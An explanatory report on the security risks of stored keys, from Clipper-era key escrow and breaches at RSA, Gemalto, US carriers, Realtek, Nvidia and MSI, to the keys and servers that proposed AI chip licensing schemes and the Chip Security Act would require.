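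The comparison with backup works well for stored files. A firm that loses the key to its encrypted accounts loses the accounts, so it is reasonable to accept some risk of theft to prevent that. But nobody needs a backup of the key to a telephone call, because if the key fails the two callers can agree on another. Abelson and colleagues saw hardly any user demand for recovering such keys. They added that few commercial users needed to recover any key within two hours, and that businesses usually had no need to do it in secret. A firm's own backup also exposes only that firm. If a thousand firms each keep their own, a thief has to break in a thousand times to steal them all, whereas a commercial center that served every firm could lose everything in one theft. The in-house agents allowed from 1996 would have kept much of this separation, so they were the defenders' best answer to the charge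 of concentration.

Auditing was a weaker safeguard. Logs can expose an employee who releases a key without a request, and the fear of exposure may deter others. But the NSA analyst pointed out that dishonest staff could copy a key while handling it legitimately, either when a user enrolled or during a lawful release. The center's log would not record any later use of that copy.

Some cryptographers tried to slow the mass decryption of messages with stolen keys. Adi Shamir proposed that escrow agents hold only 208 bits of a 256-bit key. The other 48 bits would be chosen at random for each session or file, and anyone using the escrowed bits would have to find the rest by trial. Denning put the search time at about one minute on special hardware. A thief who stole every escrowed key could read any single message in about a minute, but a million messages would take one such machine 694 days.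 The delay would therefore protect the public from mass reading better than it would protect a chosen victim. It would also shrink as hardware improved, and a machine a thousand times faster would decrypt the million messages in about 17 hours.

### What *Keys Under Doormats* added

When police and intelligence officials again asked for access to encrypted data, Abelson and colleagues judged in 2015 that the security risks of such access had become far graver than in the internet's early years. Encryption by then protected phones, payments and everyday messages, and designers had adopted forward secrecy and authenticated encryption, both of which are hard to combine with stored keys. The later paper also gave more attention to jurisdiction. A phone maker that opened its products to the American police would face the same demand from other governments, and each country given access would add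 officials, procedures and places to attack. They argued that the burden should be on governments to publish concrete technical requirements that outsiders could examine.

By 2015, critics of key escrow could also cite attacks on systems built for lawful access. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone switches to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. The intruders took over equipment built to copy calls, and no escrowed key was involved. The case therefore supports the objection that built-in access gives attackers a new path, but it does not show how well an escrow agent could guard stored keys. The closest evidence on that question comes from companies that stored their customers' secrets for commercial reasons.

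### RSA's SecurID seeds, 2011

A SecurID token is a small device that shows a new code, typically every 60 seconds. Its owner types in the code when logging in to an employer's network. The token calculates the code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The employer's server has the same seed, does the same calculation and compares the results. RSA, which made the tokens, also kept copies of the seeds so that it could resupply customers who lost their seeds. About 40 million tokens were in use in 2011.

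In March 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, announced that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. They had got in by emailing employees a spreadsheet that contained malicious code. RSA never published a full list of what they took, but former employees told Andy Greenberg, for a 2021 *Wired* article, that the intruders had reached the store of seeds.

A token's seed is a key that doesn't decrypt data but lets a thief calculate every code the token will ever show. To log in, the thief must also learn which employee has that token and obtain the employee's username and PIN, perhaps with a deceptive email. In June 2011 Coviello confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer. Lockheed said it had stopped them before they took any customer or employee data.

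Nobody could load a new seed into a sealed token, so the only fix was to replace it. RSA offered replacements to customers who used their tokens mainly to protect corporate networks and intellectual property, and extra monitoring to those, such as banks, who had given tokens to large numbers of consumers. EMC, RSA's parent company, put the cost at $66 million for the second quarter of 2011. That is only $1.65 for each token in use, which reflects the limited replacement offer, and it excludes the time customers spent distributing new tokens. Once a customer had switched, the old seeds were useless, unlike a stolen decryption key, which can still decrypt older data.

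This is the clearest case of the danger Abelson and colleagues had described. A company kept a backup of its customers' secrets, and attackers broke into the company to reach the customers. Chip licensing designs that store a secret shared with each chip would create a similar database.

### SIM card keys and Gemalto, 2010 to 2011

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the mobile operator keeps a copy. When a phone connects to a second-generation (2G) network, the network sends it an unencrypted random number. The phone and the network each combine that number with the secret key to calculate a session key for the call. Anyone who records the radio signal and has the SIM's key can calculate the same session key, for old recordings as well as new calls. The SIM's key therefore works much like Clipper's unit key.

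Gemalto, a Dutch company, made about two billion SIM cards a year and sent their keys to mobile operators in files. In February 2015, *The Intercept* published documents from Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor, describing a joint operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to search the emails of people at SIM makers and operators for key files sent between the companies. According to the documents, the operation collected 300,000 keys from a single Somali operator. In one slide, GCHQ also claimed access to Gemalto's entire network.

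Gemalto investigated for less than a week and concluded that the attack was much less extensive. It accepted that the two agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but found that they had breached only its office networks, which did not hold the keys. It said a massive theft could not have happened because by 2010 it was sending most files through a secure transfer system. It also said that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator and that stolen keys would expose only 2G calls.

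Neither account is impartial. Gemalto had customers to reassure, and it was looking for traces of skilled intruders four years after the event. The slide was an internal boast about a recent success. Gemalto's point about the Somali operator is specific enough to be credible, but it implies only that those keys were stolen from another supplier. Its claim about newer networks is weaker. 3G and 4G phones also derive their session keys from the secret in the SIM, so the claim holds only if the operators had protected further secrets of their own. In both accounts, the thieves mainly wanted keys in transit. The NSA analyst had warned in 1998 that spies could intercept recovery secrets in the same way, as they passed between the user, the center and the police.

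A stolen SIM key cannot be changed remotely, so each affected subscriber would need a new card. Assuming $2 per subscriber for the card and postage, replacing 300,000 cards would cost $600,000, which an operator could afford. But operators did not know which keys the agencies had, and Gemalto announced no recall. Any stolen keys would have kept working until subscribers changed their cards for other reasons.

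### The wiretap systems of US carriers, 2024

A 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to copy a customer's calls for the police when a court orders it. The systems they built for this concentrate two valuable things, the power to start an interception and the list of people under surveillance, but hold no keys to customers' encrypted messages.

In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, known as Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of carriers including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed part of this in a joint statement in November. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some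 information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The agencies did not publish how much of the information covered by those requests was taken, but a foreign government could have learned from it which of its agents the FBI was watching.

The wiretap systems were probably not responsible for all of the damage. The hackers were already deep inside the carriers' networks, where they could get call records and unencrypted calls by other routes. Messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt, stayed unreadable to anyone who controlled only the network, and in December American officials advised people to use them. If those messages had carried recovery fields, the hackers would still have needed to steal the center's master key or send requests convincing enough that the center used the key for them.

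The carriers had no stolen key to replace, so they had to search their networks for the intruders, close the openings the intruders had used and check for any others they had left. In December, a CISA official said it was impossible to predict when the hackers would be fully evicted. By the end of that month, the White House had counted nine affected companies, and AT&T and Verizon said their networks were clear. No total cost has been published.

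## The keys and servers an AI chip licensing scheme would need

James Petrie has published two designs for AI chip licensing in enough detail to show which keys and servers such a scheme would need. No regulator yet licenses AI chips, so there is no record of how well a regulator would guard those keys.

He built on two 2024 reports that had proposed such licenses in broader terms. One was *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the American research institute RAND. The other was the CNAS report, which used the term "operating licenses". In the CNAS version, a security module on each chip would check that the license was valid and the firmware up to date, and would block the chip if either check failed.

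### A license in the firmware design

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, proposed adding offline licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. Suppose a cloud company owns a chip with the device ID 5021. One license would go through these steps:

1. The company sends the regulator the IDs of its chips, by email or through a web portal. The regulator may also require the owner's name, the chips' location and the purpose of the work.
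2. The regulator decides whether the company may use those chips.
3. For chip 5021, the regulator writes a short file containing the device ID, a license ID (say 17) and a number of clock cycles. It signs the file with its license-signing key and returns it.
4. When the chip starts up, it checks that its firmware is genuine and then looks for a license in its memory. It accepts license 17 if the device ID is its own, it has never used a license numbered 17 or higher, the allowance is reasonable and the signature matches the regulator's public key.
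5. The chip records that it has used license 17 and adds the cycles to its allowance. It subtracts them again as it runs.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more computing until the owner supplies one.

Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 data-center chip. If the owner switches the chip off after one day, the remaining six days are lost, because the design does not assume that the chip has rewritable memory safe from tampering. Owners would therefore want a few spare licenses for each chip, and if the chip were stolen, each spare would let it run for another week.

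The chip also has to keep its record of used licenses in memory that the owner can't erase, or the owner could reuse an old license. Petrie suggests eFuses, which a chip can blow once and never restore, but he thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license used one fuse and the chip had 100 left, weekly licenses would use them all up in less than two years. To make the fuses last five years, each license would have to run for about 18 days, and the regulator might have to wait that long, instead of a week, for an unauthorized chip to stop.

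For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie proposes a live exchange. Each time the chip started, it would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign it immediately if the owner already had approval. The chip would no longer have to keep a record of old licenses, but the license-signing key would be more exposed because a networked licensing server would need constant access to it to sign requests whenever chips restarted. With numbered licenses, the regulator's staff could sign a month's supply on a computer that never connects to a network.

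### A license in the off-switch design

Petrie's 2025 design moves the check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small "security blocks" would each control something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data. Anyone trying to unlock the chip in a laboratory would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

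Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a 128-bit nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and a controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks. The owner sends them to the regulator, which signs a separate license for each nonce. A block that receives a valid license adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it lets through. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations fail. An old license won't work because it contains an old nonce.

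The server issuing these licenses would have to sign them very quickly. In one estimate, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licenses per block per day, which makes two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. (His five-year total of 36 trillion is ten times what these figures give, though it would be right for 10,000 blocks a chip.) The regulator could use hardware security modules, which are protected devices that use a key internally and are designed never to reveal it. The fastest commercial models make around 20,000 signatures of this kind a second, so a handful could do the routine work.

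After a power failure, a data center with 100,000 chips would need 100 million licenses before it could work again, which is more than an hour of the whole system's normal output. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips. Longer licenses would also reduce the routine load, but they wouldn't help after a restart, when every allowance is zero. At these volumes nobody could review each license by hand, so the license-signing key would have to be in machines that sign automatically.

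The main 2025 design also does not identify which chip a license is for, because its random nonce contains no device ID. Suppose an inspector finds that 500 of a company's 1,000 chips are missing. Under the firmware design, the regulator could stop licensing those 500 device IDs. Under the 2025 design, it could halve the company's quota, but without separate proof of which chip produced each nonce, it could not tell whether the remaining licenses went to the chips in the building or to the missing ones. Petrie treats authorization decisions as outside the paper's scope, but one of the alternative blocks includes a unique block ID in its nonce, which would tie each license to one place on one chip.

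### Where the regulator's public key sits

In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key is inside the firmware, so whoever holds the firmware-signing key can replace the regulator's key or remove the licensing check. In practice, the chip maker would have final control over every chip, whatever authority the law gave the regulator. One advantage is that if somebody stole the license-signing key, the chip maker could send out a new public key in an ordinary update.

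In the 2025 design, the factory builds the public key into the wiring of every security block, where firmware updates cannot change it. Petrie prefers this to antifuses, a kind of memory that the factory writes once after making the chip, because somebody could write the wrong key into them by accident or on purpose. Somebody could still substitute a key while engineers were designing the chip, so Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips.

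Hardwiring fits poorly with Petrie's other suggestion, which is to use a different license-signing key for each batch of chips. Manufacturers print a chip's wiring with patterned plates called masks, so each new key would require at least one new mask, and masks for advanced chips are expensive. Designers could wire in many public keys and use an antifuse to select one for each batch, but this would bring back the post-manufacture step Petrie wanted to avoid.

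The thousands of blocks defend against someone who has the chip, but not against someone who has the license-signing key, because every block of this type on a chip accepts the same signature.

### Secrets shared between chip and regulator

A chip that only checks signatures contains no secret that could be used to forge a license. Petrie nevertheless proposes adding some blocks that contain secrets, in case a quantum computer or a new mathematical method breaks the public-key blocks. The regulator would need a copy of every secret, so it would hold the kind of database that Clipper's escrow agents kept.

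In one version, the factory writes a random 256-bit key into each block and gives the regulator a copy. To license a block, the regulator combines the block's nonce with the block's key using AES, a standard secret-key cipher. The block does the same calculation and accepts the license if the results match. RSA's SecurID tokens similarly relied on shared seeds.

A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so the database for 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips would take up:

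1,000 × 1,000,000 × 32 bytes = 32,000,000,000 bytes, or 32 gigabytes

That is about 3,200 times the size of one Clipper agent's list for a million chips, but it would still fit on a cheap memory stick. Using one key per chip would cut the total to 32 megabytes. The regulator could also store only a 32-byte master key and calculate each block's key from it and the block's ID when needed. The master key would then be enough to recreate all the others, as with the seeds in the first version of Clipper's programming procedure.

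Another version uses random bits instead of a cipher. The factory stores them in each block and gives the regulator a copy, and each nonce specifies which of those bits a license must contain. If the secret is 10110010 and the nonce specifies positions 2, 5 and 7, the correct license is 001. Every license reveals more of the secret to anyone watching, so the secret has to be long. Petrie proposes 10,000 bits for each block, with 50 in each license. After about 100 licenses over five years, an observer would know at most half of the secret. For a typical nonce, the observer would know 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest. At one guess a second, that would take up to 2<sup>25</sup> seconds, or about a year. An attacker who could keep restarting the block might do better by waiting for a nonce that specified mostly known bits.

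Someone who stole the regulator's copy of the secrets would not need to guess. At 1,250 bytes a block, the secrets for 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips would take up 1.25 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk.

Petrie intends these blocks to supplement the public-key ones on the same chip. A thief would then need both the license-signing key and the database to run the whole chip normally, which is an improvement if different organizations hold them. If the same licensing server uses both, a single break-in might give a thief both. Lawful owners would also depend on both, because a regulator that lost the only copy of the database could no longer license those blocks.

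### Who would hold each key, and which exist today

| Secret or service | Purpose | Likely holder | In use today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Marks firmware as genuine | Chip maker | Yes |
| License-signing key | Makes licenses valid | Regulator, or several regulators jointly | No |
| Device identity keys | Prove which chip sent a message | One inside each chip | Yes, on chips such as the H100 |
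| Device certificate authority | Vouches for the device identity keys | Chip maker | Yes |
| Chip registry | Records who has each chip, and where | Regulator | Only in part, as makers' sales records |
| Licensing server | Receives requests, decides them and returns licenses | Regulator, possibly with the chip maker's help | No |
| Database of shared secrets | Licenses blocks that don't use public keys | Regulator | No |

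The firmware-signing key already protects chips from altered software. Petrie quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, which lists code authentication, protection against returning to older firmware, and key revocation. A controller checks the firmware before it lets the processor start. Petrie infers that the chip has all the features the firmware design most needs, though it isn't clear how much secure memory is free for recording licenses. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but notes that this depends on chip details that manufacturers don't publish.

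A device ID is like a serial number, which anyone can copy. A device identity key gives better evidence because the chip can sign a message with it and a verifier can check the signature. Nvidia puts a private key of this kind into each H100 at the factory and certifies the matching public key through its own certificate authority. Customers already use these keys to check that a rented chip is genuine and running the expected firmware. In a licensing scheme, the same keys could prove that a chip had used its last license, or that a nonce came from a registered chip. The certificate authority's key would then matter as much as any single device's, since whoever held it could certify keys for chips that didn't exist.

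The registry contains no secret keys, but the regulator would need it to make sensible licensing decisions. Smugglers would have to apply for licenses under false names, and the regulator would need ownership records and inspections to detect this. Chip makers know who bought each chip but may not know who has it now. Anyone who could alter the registry might obtain genuine licenses for smuggled chips without stealing a signing key.

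Petrie does not name a regulator but thinks chip makers should not decide license applications, because they have a conflict of interest. A chip maker might approve a customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. He would still let chip makers distribute approved licenses from their existing servers. This also helps security, because a server that only delivers finished licenses doesn't need the license-signing key, and the chip will reject any license an intruder changes.

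The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, a service that lets customers pay to activate features already built into some of Intel's Xeon server processors, such as a circuit for compressing data. The customer's software loads a signed, processor-specific activation file into the processor, which checks it against a key certificate in its permanent memory and switches the feature on. A processor without the license still does its ordinary work, so a forger would gain only some extra features, and a fault in the licensing system would not shut down a data center. Intel On Demand shows that a processor can check a license, but it gives little evidence about a system that stops the whole chip every week unless somebody renews its permission.

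### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the US bill that comes closest to requiring any of this, is not yet law. Its supporters want to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House passed its version of the defense bill by 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). A news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Jim Banks in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) said that the Chip Security Act would be in the main package of amendments to the Senate's version, which had by then stalled.

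On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act to the defense bill. Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that this was the last approval needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but the final text was still unreleased on December 4.

The wording may therefore still change. In June, Representative Huizenga (2026) offered the House a detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data-center chips sent abroad, so that officials could check for illegal diversion. The mechanism could be a site inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, an electronic location check, or another method that Commerce finds reliable. Commerce could choose different mechanisms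 for different regions and customers.

The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that might hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A license that halts the chip would fall under the same exception. But this exception doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring such mechanisms, and another clause leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged. The text doesn't settle whether those powers would already allow mandatory licensing.

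Commerce would also have to study stronger mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more. The study would cover ways to prevent unauthorized chip use, how easily someone could tamper with each method, and whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities. Commerce could require improved mechanisms within two years of finishing an assessment. The exception for kill switches applies here too, so a compulsory license would probably need another legal basis.

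Another provision would let Commerce record the location and current user of every exported chip and require companies to supply this information. The record would serve as the chip registry that a licensing scheme needs, but its accuracy would depend on the checks behind it. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* is a blog post by Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise. Rehman points out that an earlier committee version calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. The June version has the same wording. A company that knew when inspectors were coming could borrow chips to replace the ones it had sold.

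The version that a House committee passed in March required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text replaced this with a requirement consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which gives the department more freedom to choose a weak mechanism.

### The keys that location checks would need

Inspections and company statements require an accurate registry but no keys in the chip. The electronic check would time a signal, or ping. A "landmark" server at a known place would send a nonce to the chip, the chip would sign it with its device identity key and return it, and the server would measure the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly is not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away. A slow reply is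 harder to interpret, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

The signature prevents a smuggler from leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer for a chip in another country. For this to work, the system needs:

- a device identity key in each chip
- a certificate authority to vouch for those keys
- a registry that matches each chip to its owner and approved location
- landmark servers, with keys of their own to authenticate the measurements they report
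- the chip maker's firmware-signing key, if firmware handles the reply.

A location check needs no license-signing key, because a chip that fails it keeps running. Officials learn that something may be wrong and have to investigate. A thief who copied one chip's device key could give a false location for that chip but could not switch off anyone else's. Stealing the firmware-signing key would let a thief do more damage, because firmware signed with it can change what a chip does.

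Chip makers have said different things in public and in private about how difficult this would be. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

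Nvidia's later actions are better evidence. On November 30, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The system already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system shows that Nvidia can collect location evidence from customers who cooperate. A smuggler has no reason to install the software, so the evidence that a chip was smuggled would be the absence of reports from it.

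If location checks became compulsory and Commerce chose electronic checks, chip makers and officials would build and maintain most of what a licensing scheme needs, including the registry and a system of device identity keys. A later government that wanted to license chips through firmware would have to add a license-signing key, a licensing server and a software update.

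## Firmware and code-signing keys that were stolen or leaked

No regulator has ever held a license-signing key for AI chips, but companies have signed software and firmware for decades, and outsiders have obtained some of their keys.

A software publisher usually signs Windows programs with a key that a certificate authority has vouched for in a code-signing certificate. Windows accepts signatures from many publishers, and the authority can revoke any one certificate. A hardware root key is much harder to replace, and the key that signs an AI chip's firmware is either a root key or just below one in the chain of trust.

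### Stuxnet's signed drivers

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Its creators built it to sabotage an industrial plant, probably in Iran, by secretly reprogramming the Siemens controllers that ran the machinery. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a February 2011 analysis by the antivirus company Symantec, counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran.

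Two of the worm's files were drivers, which run inside the Windows kernel and can control the whole machine. One started with Windows and loaded the rest of the worm into other programs. The other hid the worm's files on USB drives. From January 2010 both drivers carried valid signatures from Realtek, a Taiwanese chip company that had nothing to do with them.

The signatures made the drivers look ordinary. Chappell writes in *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader* that 32-bit Windows would load an unsigned driver but noted the missing signature. Some security software also trusted signed files more than unsigned ones. In *Stuxnet Under the Microscope*, an analysis for the antivirus company ESET, Matrosov, Rodionov and colleagues saw this as a serious problem for whitelisting, in which a computer runs only programs that meet set conditions of trust. A driver signed in a reputable company's name can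 meet those conditions.

Stuxnet got onto computers through USB drives, local networks and several flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed, not through its signatures. A version from June 2009 had no signed drivers and still reached its targets. The March 2010 version accounts for 69 percent of the roughly 12,000 infections whose history Symantec could trace, but it was also the first to use a new flaw in the way Windows handled shortcut files. The figures therefore don't show how much of its spread was due to the signatures and how much to the new flaw.

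The dates suggest that the attackers had to wait for a certificate. Chappell found that one driver's timestamps put its construction on January 2, 2009, and its signing on January 26, 2010, more than a year later. The attackers built and signed the other driver on that same January day. (Symantec dates the signing to January 25, which may be a difference of time zone.)

### How the certificates came to light

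The antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the Stuxnet worm on June 17, 2010. The certificate authority Verisign revoked Realtek's certificate on July 16, 29 days after that report and 172 days after the attackers first used the certificate. According to Softpedia's *New Stuxnet Related Malware Signed Using Certificate from JMicron*, Realtek agreed to the revocation and the certificate had already expired.

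One day later ESET found another Stuxnet driver, this one signed with a certificate belonging to JMicron, a second Taiwanese hardware company. In *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries*, the ESET researcher Pierre-Marc Bureau (2010) gave its build date as July 14. Bureau couldn't tell whether the attackers had switched certificates because the first one had been exposed. Revocation can't have been the reason, since the new driver was built two days before it, but the publicity since June might have been. The attackers may also have needed a certificate that hadn't expired. JMicron's was valid until July 2012, according to *Another Signed Stuxnet Binary*, which Sean wrote for the security company F-Secure.

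At first nobody knew whether the attackers had stolen JMicron's key or tricked a certificate authority into issuing a certificate in JMicron's name. Goretsky (2010), in *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568*, checked a package of JMicron's genuine drivers and found the same certificate, which showed that the key had been stolen. Verisign revoked the certificate on July 22, five days after ESET's discovery.

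Revoking the certificates used to sign Stuxnet did little for anyone already infected. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, published on Securelist, explains that the signed driver would still load without a warning and that revocation only stopped the thieves from signing anything new. Genuine Realtek and JMicron drivers kept working for the same reason.

A certificate authority can try to cancel old signatures by backdating the revocation, but this also cancels legitimate ones. Suppose a thief signs malware with a hardware company's key on day 100 and the authority learns of it on day 272. If the authority revokes the certificate from day 272, the malware's signature remains valid because a trusted timestamp shows it was made earlier. If it revokes the certificate from day 100, the malware's signature fails, but so does the signature on every genuine driver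 the company released between those days. A company with millions of customers has good reason to resist backdating.

### What nobody has explained about the theft

Neither Realtek nor JMicron appears to have publicly explained how its key got out. Both had offices in the Hsinchu Science Park in Taiwan, and much of the speculation is based on this. Symantec suggested that someone may have physically entered both companies. Kaspersky's researchers thought the keys could have been taken by an insider or by a trojan that stole data from infected computers. Bureau added that the attackers might have bought the certificates from someone else who had stolen them.

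According to a later Securelist post, Kaspersky's network had detected the JMicron driver only twice since July 20, once in Russia and once in Ukraine, and the researchers couldn't find the program that was supposed to install it. The driver may have been meant for a few chosen targets, or the attackers may have abandoned it.

Another case in 2011 weakens the burglary theory a little. One driver in Duqu, a spying program closely related to Stuxnet, had a valid signature from a company headquartered in Taipei, well away from Hsinchu. In *W32.Duqu*, an analysis now hosted by Broadcom, Symantec says it believes the attackers stole that company's private key too. Three thefts from Taiwanese companies suggest a group that could get such keys repeatedly, by whatever method, more than they suggest a single lucky burglary at a business park.

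Most victims had no connection to these companies, but their Windows computers still trusted software signed with the companies' keys. An attacker could therefore look for whichever of many publishers protected its keys least carefully, which isn't possible with a chip that accepts firmware from only one publisher.

### Nvidia's expired certificates, 2022

In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took what was supposedly a terabyte of data, including hardware schematics, firmware and employee data. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* recounts that the group threatened to publish the data unless Nvidia removed limits on cryptocurrency mining from some of its graphics cards. The files it released included two code-signing certificates with their private keys.

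The leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. But within days of the leak, people were signing malware with them. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) mentions at least two such files on VirusTotal, where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

Windows normally accepts a signature from an expired certificate only if a trusted timestamp shows that the owner signed before the expiry date, and a thief can't get an honest timestamp for a past date. But Microsoft made an exception for drivers, presumably to keep old hardware working. Windows will load a driver without a timestamp if the publisher's certificate dates from before July 29, 2015, and leads back to an authority on an approved list. A stolen key from that period therefore stays useful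 after its certificate expires, for as long as Windows keeps the exception.

Reports disagree about whether one or both certificates qualified. Vumetric counts only the one that expired in 2014, because the other expired in 2018, after the cut-off. Security researcher Bill Demirkapi, cited in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*, says both did. Vumetric's reason is not a good one, because the rule depends on the date of issue, and the second certificate could well have been issued before the end of July 2015.

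Revocation offered little protection against Nvidia's two leaked code-signing certificates because the part of Windows that checks drivers doesn't enforce revocation or expiry, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. Computers running newer versions of Windows 10 with Secure Boot on were safer because they required a stricter class of certificate than the leaked ones. Blocking the two certificates completely would also have stopped any old, genuine Nvidia driver that relied on them.

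Attackers used the leak to sign a malicious driver with a stolen Nvidia certificate. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* describes a later malicious driver that closely resembles it, but whose makers had switched to other ways of getting a signature.

The leaked certificates could be used to sign Windows software, but not the firmware inside a graphics chip, which the chip verifies with a different Nvidia key. None of these reports lists that key among the leaked files, which is mildly reassuring about how Nvidia stored it. However, Lapsus$ chose what to publish, and a thief who wanted to keep the theft secret would not publish the key at all.

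### How often stolen certificates turn up in malware

Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș (2017), in *Certified Malware*, made the first systematic measurement of code-signing abuse. They searched more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 data set for publishers' signatures (Threatpost, *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*) and found 325 signed samples. Of these, 189 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones that should fail a proper check (Security Affairs, *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software*).

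That comes to about one valid signature for every 800 samples. This ratio counts malware files, and one stolen key can sign one file or thousands, so it doesn't measure how likely a company is to lose its key. Some valid signatures also involve no theft, because criminals can obtain certificates by posing as a real business. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) studied four leading sellers in an underground market for code-signing certificates. An attacker may therefore find it easier to buy a certificate than to steal one.

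The researchers' findings on revocation, the main defense against compromised certificates, apply more directly to chips. Certificate authorities had failed to revoke two thirds of the compromised certificates in the 2017 study, according to slides for *The Broken Shield* (2018). In the full paper, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) found that authorities were slow to discover abuse, and that some then set the wrong revocation date, which left the malware's signature valid, as described above. They also found that some revocations never reached users' computers, which went on trusting the certificates.

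These figures are old, and nobody has published a comparable count of stolen keys since. VirusTotal has reported far more signed malware, around a million samples, but that total again counts files rather than keys, and people submit files to the service because they suspect them. Researchers still have no large public data set that separates stolen keys from fraudulently obtained ones, so it is hard to say whether theft has become more common.

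### MSI and Intel Boot Guard, 2023

Intel Boot Guard is much closer to the protection on an AI chip. It stops a computer from starting with firmware that the manufacturer hasn't approved, and it works through a short chain of checks:

1. The manufacturer makes a key pair and burns a hash of the public key, a short fingerprint of it, into fuses in the computer's hardware.
2. At startup, a small program signed by Intel compares the manufacturer's public key with that fingerprint.
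3. It uses the key to check a signed file called the Key Manifest, which vouches for a second key.
4. It uses the second key to check another file, the Boot Policy Manifest, which identifies the first piece of firmware allowed to run.

MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, held keys of this kind for its own products. In spring 2023 a ransom group called Money Message broke into the company and demanded payment. MSI refused, and the group began to publish its files. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, found private keys in them for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Boot Guard private keys for 116, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. (SoS-VO's *MSI's Leaked Firmware Keys Endanger Hundreds of Devices* gives 166 for Boot Guard, which looks like a slip, since other reports agree on 116.)

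MSI can't change the fingerprint in the fuses of a computer it has already sold. If the thieves had taken only the second key in the chain, MSI could in principle have used the first to approve a replacement. Both keys leaked, so Boot Guard on those computers can no longer distinguish MSI's firmware from a forgery. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* takes its title from this problem.

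The computers' owners still had some protection, because an attacker had to get forged firmware onto each machine. MSI told customers to download firmware only from its official website. This is sensible advice for customers who want genuine firmware, but it would not stop an owner from deliberately installing forged firmware.

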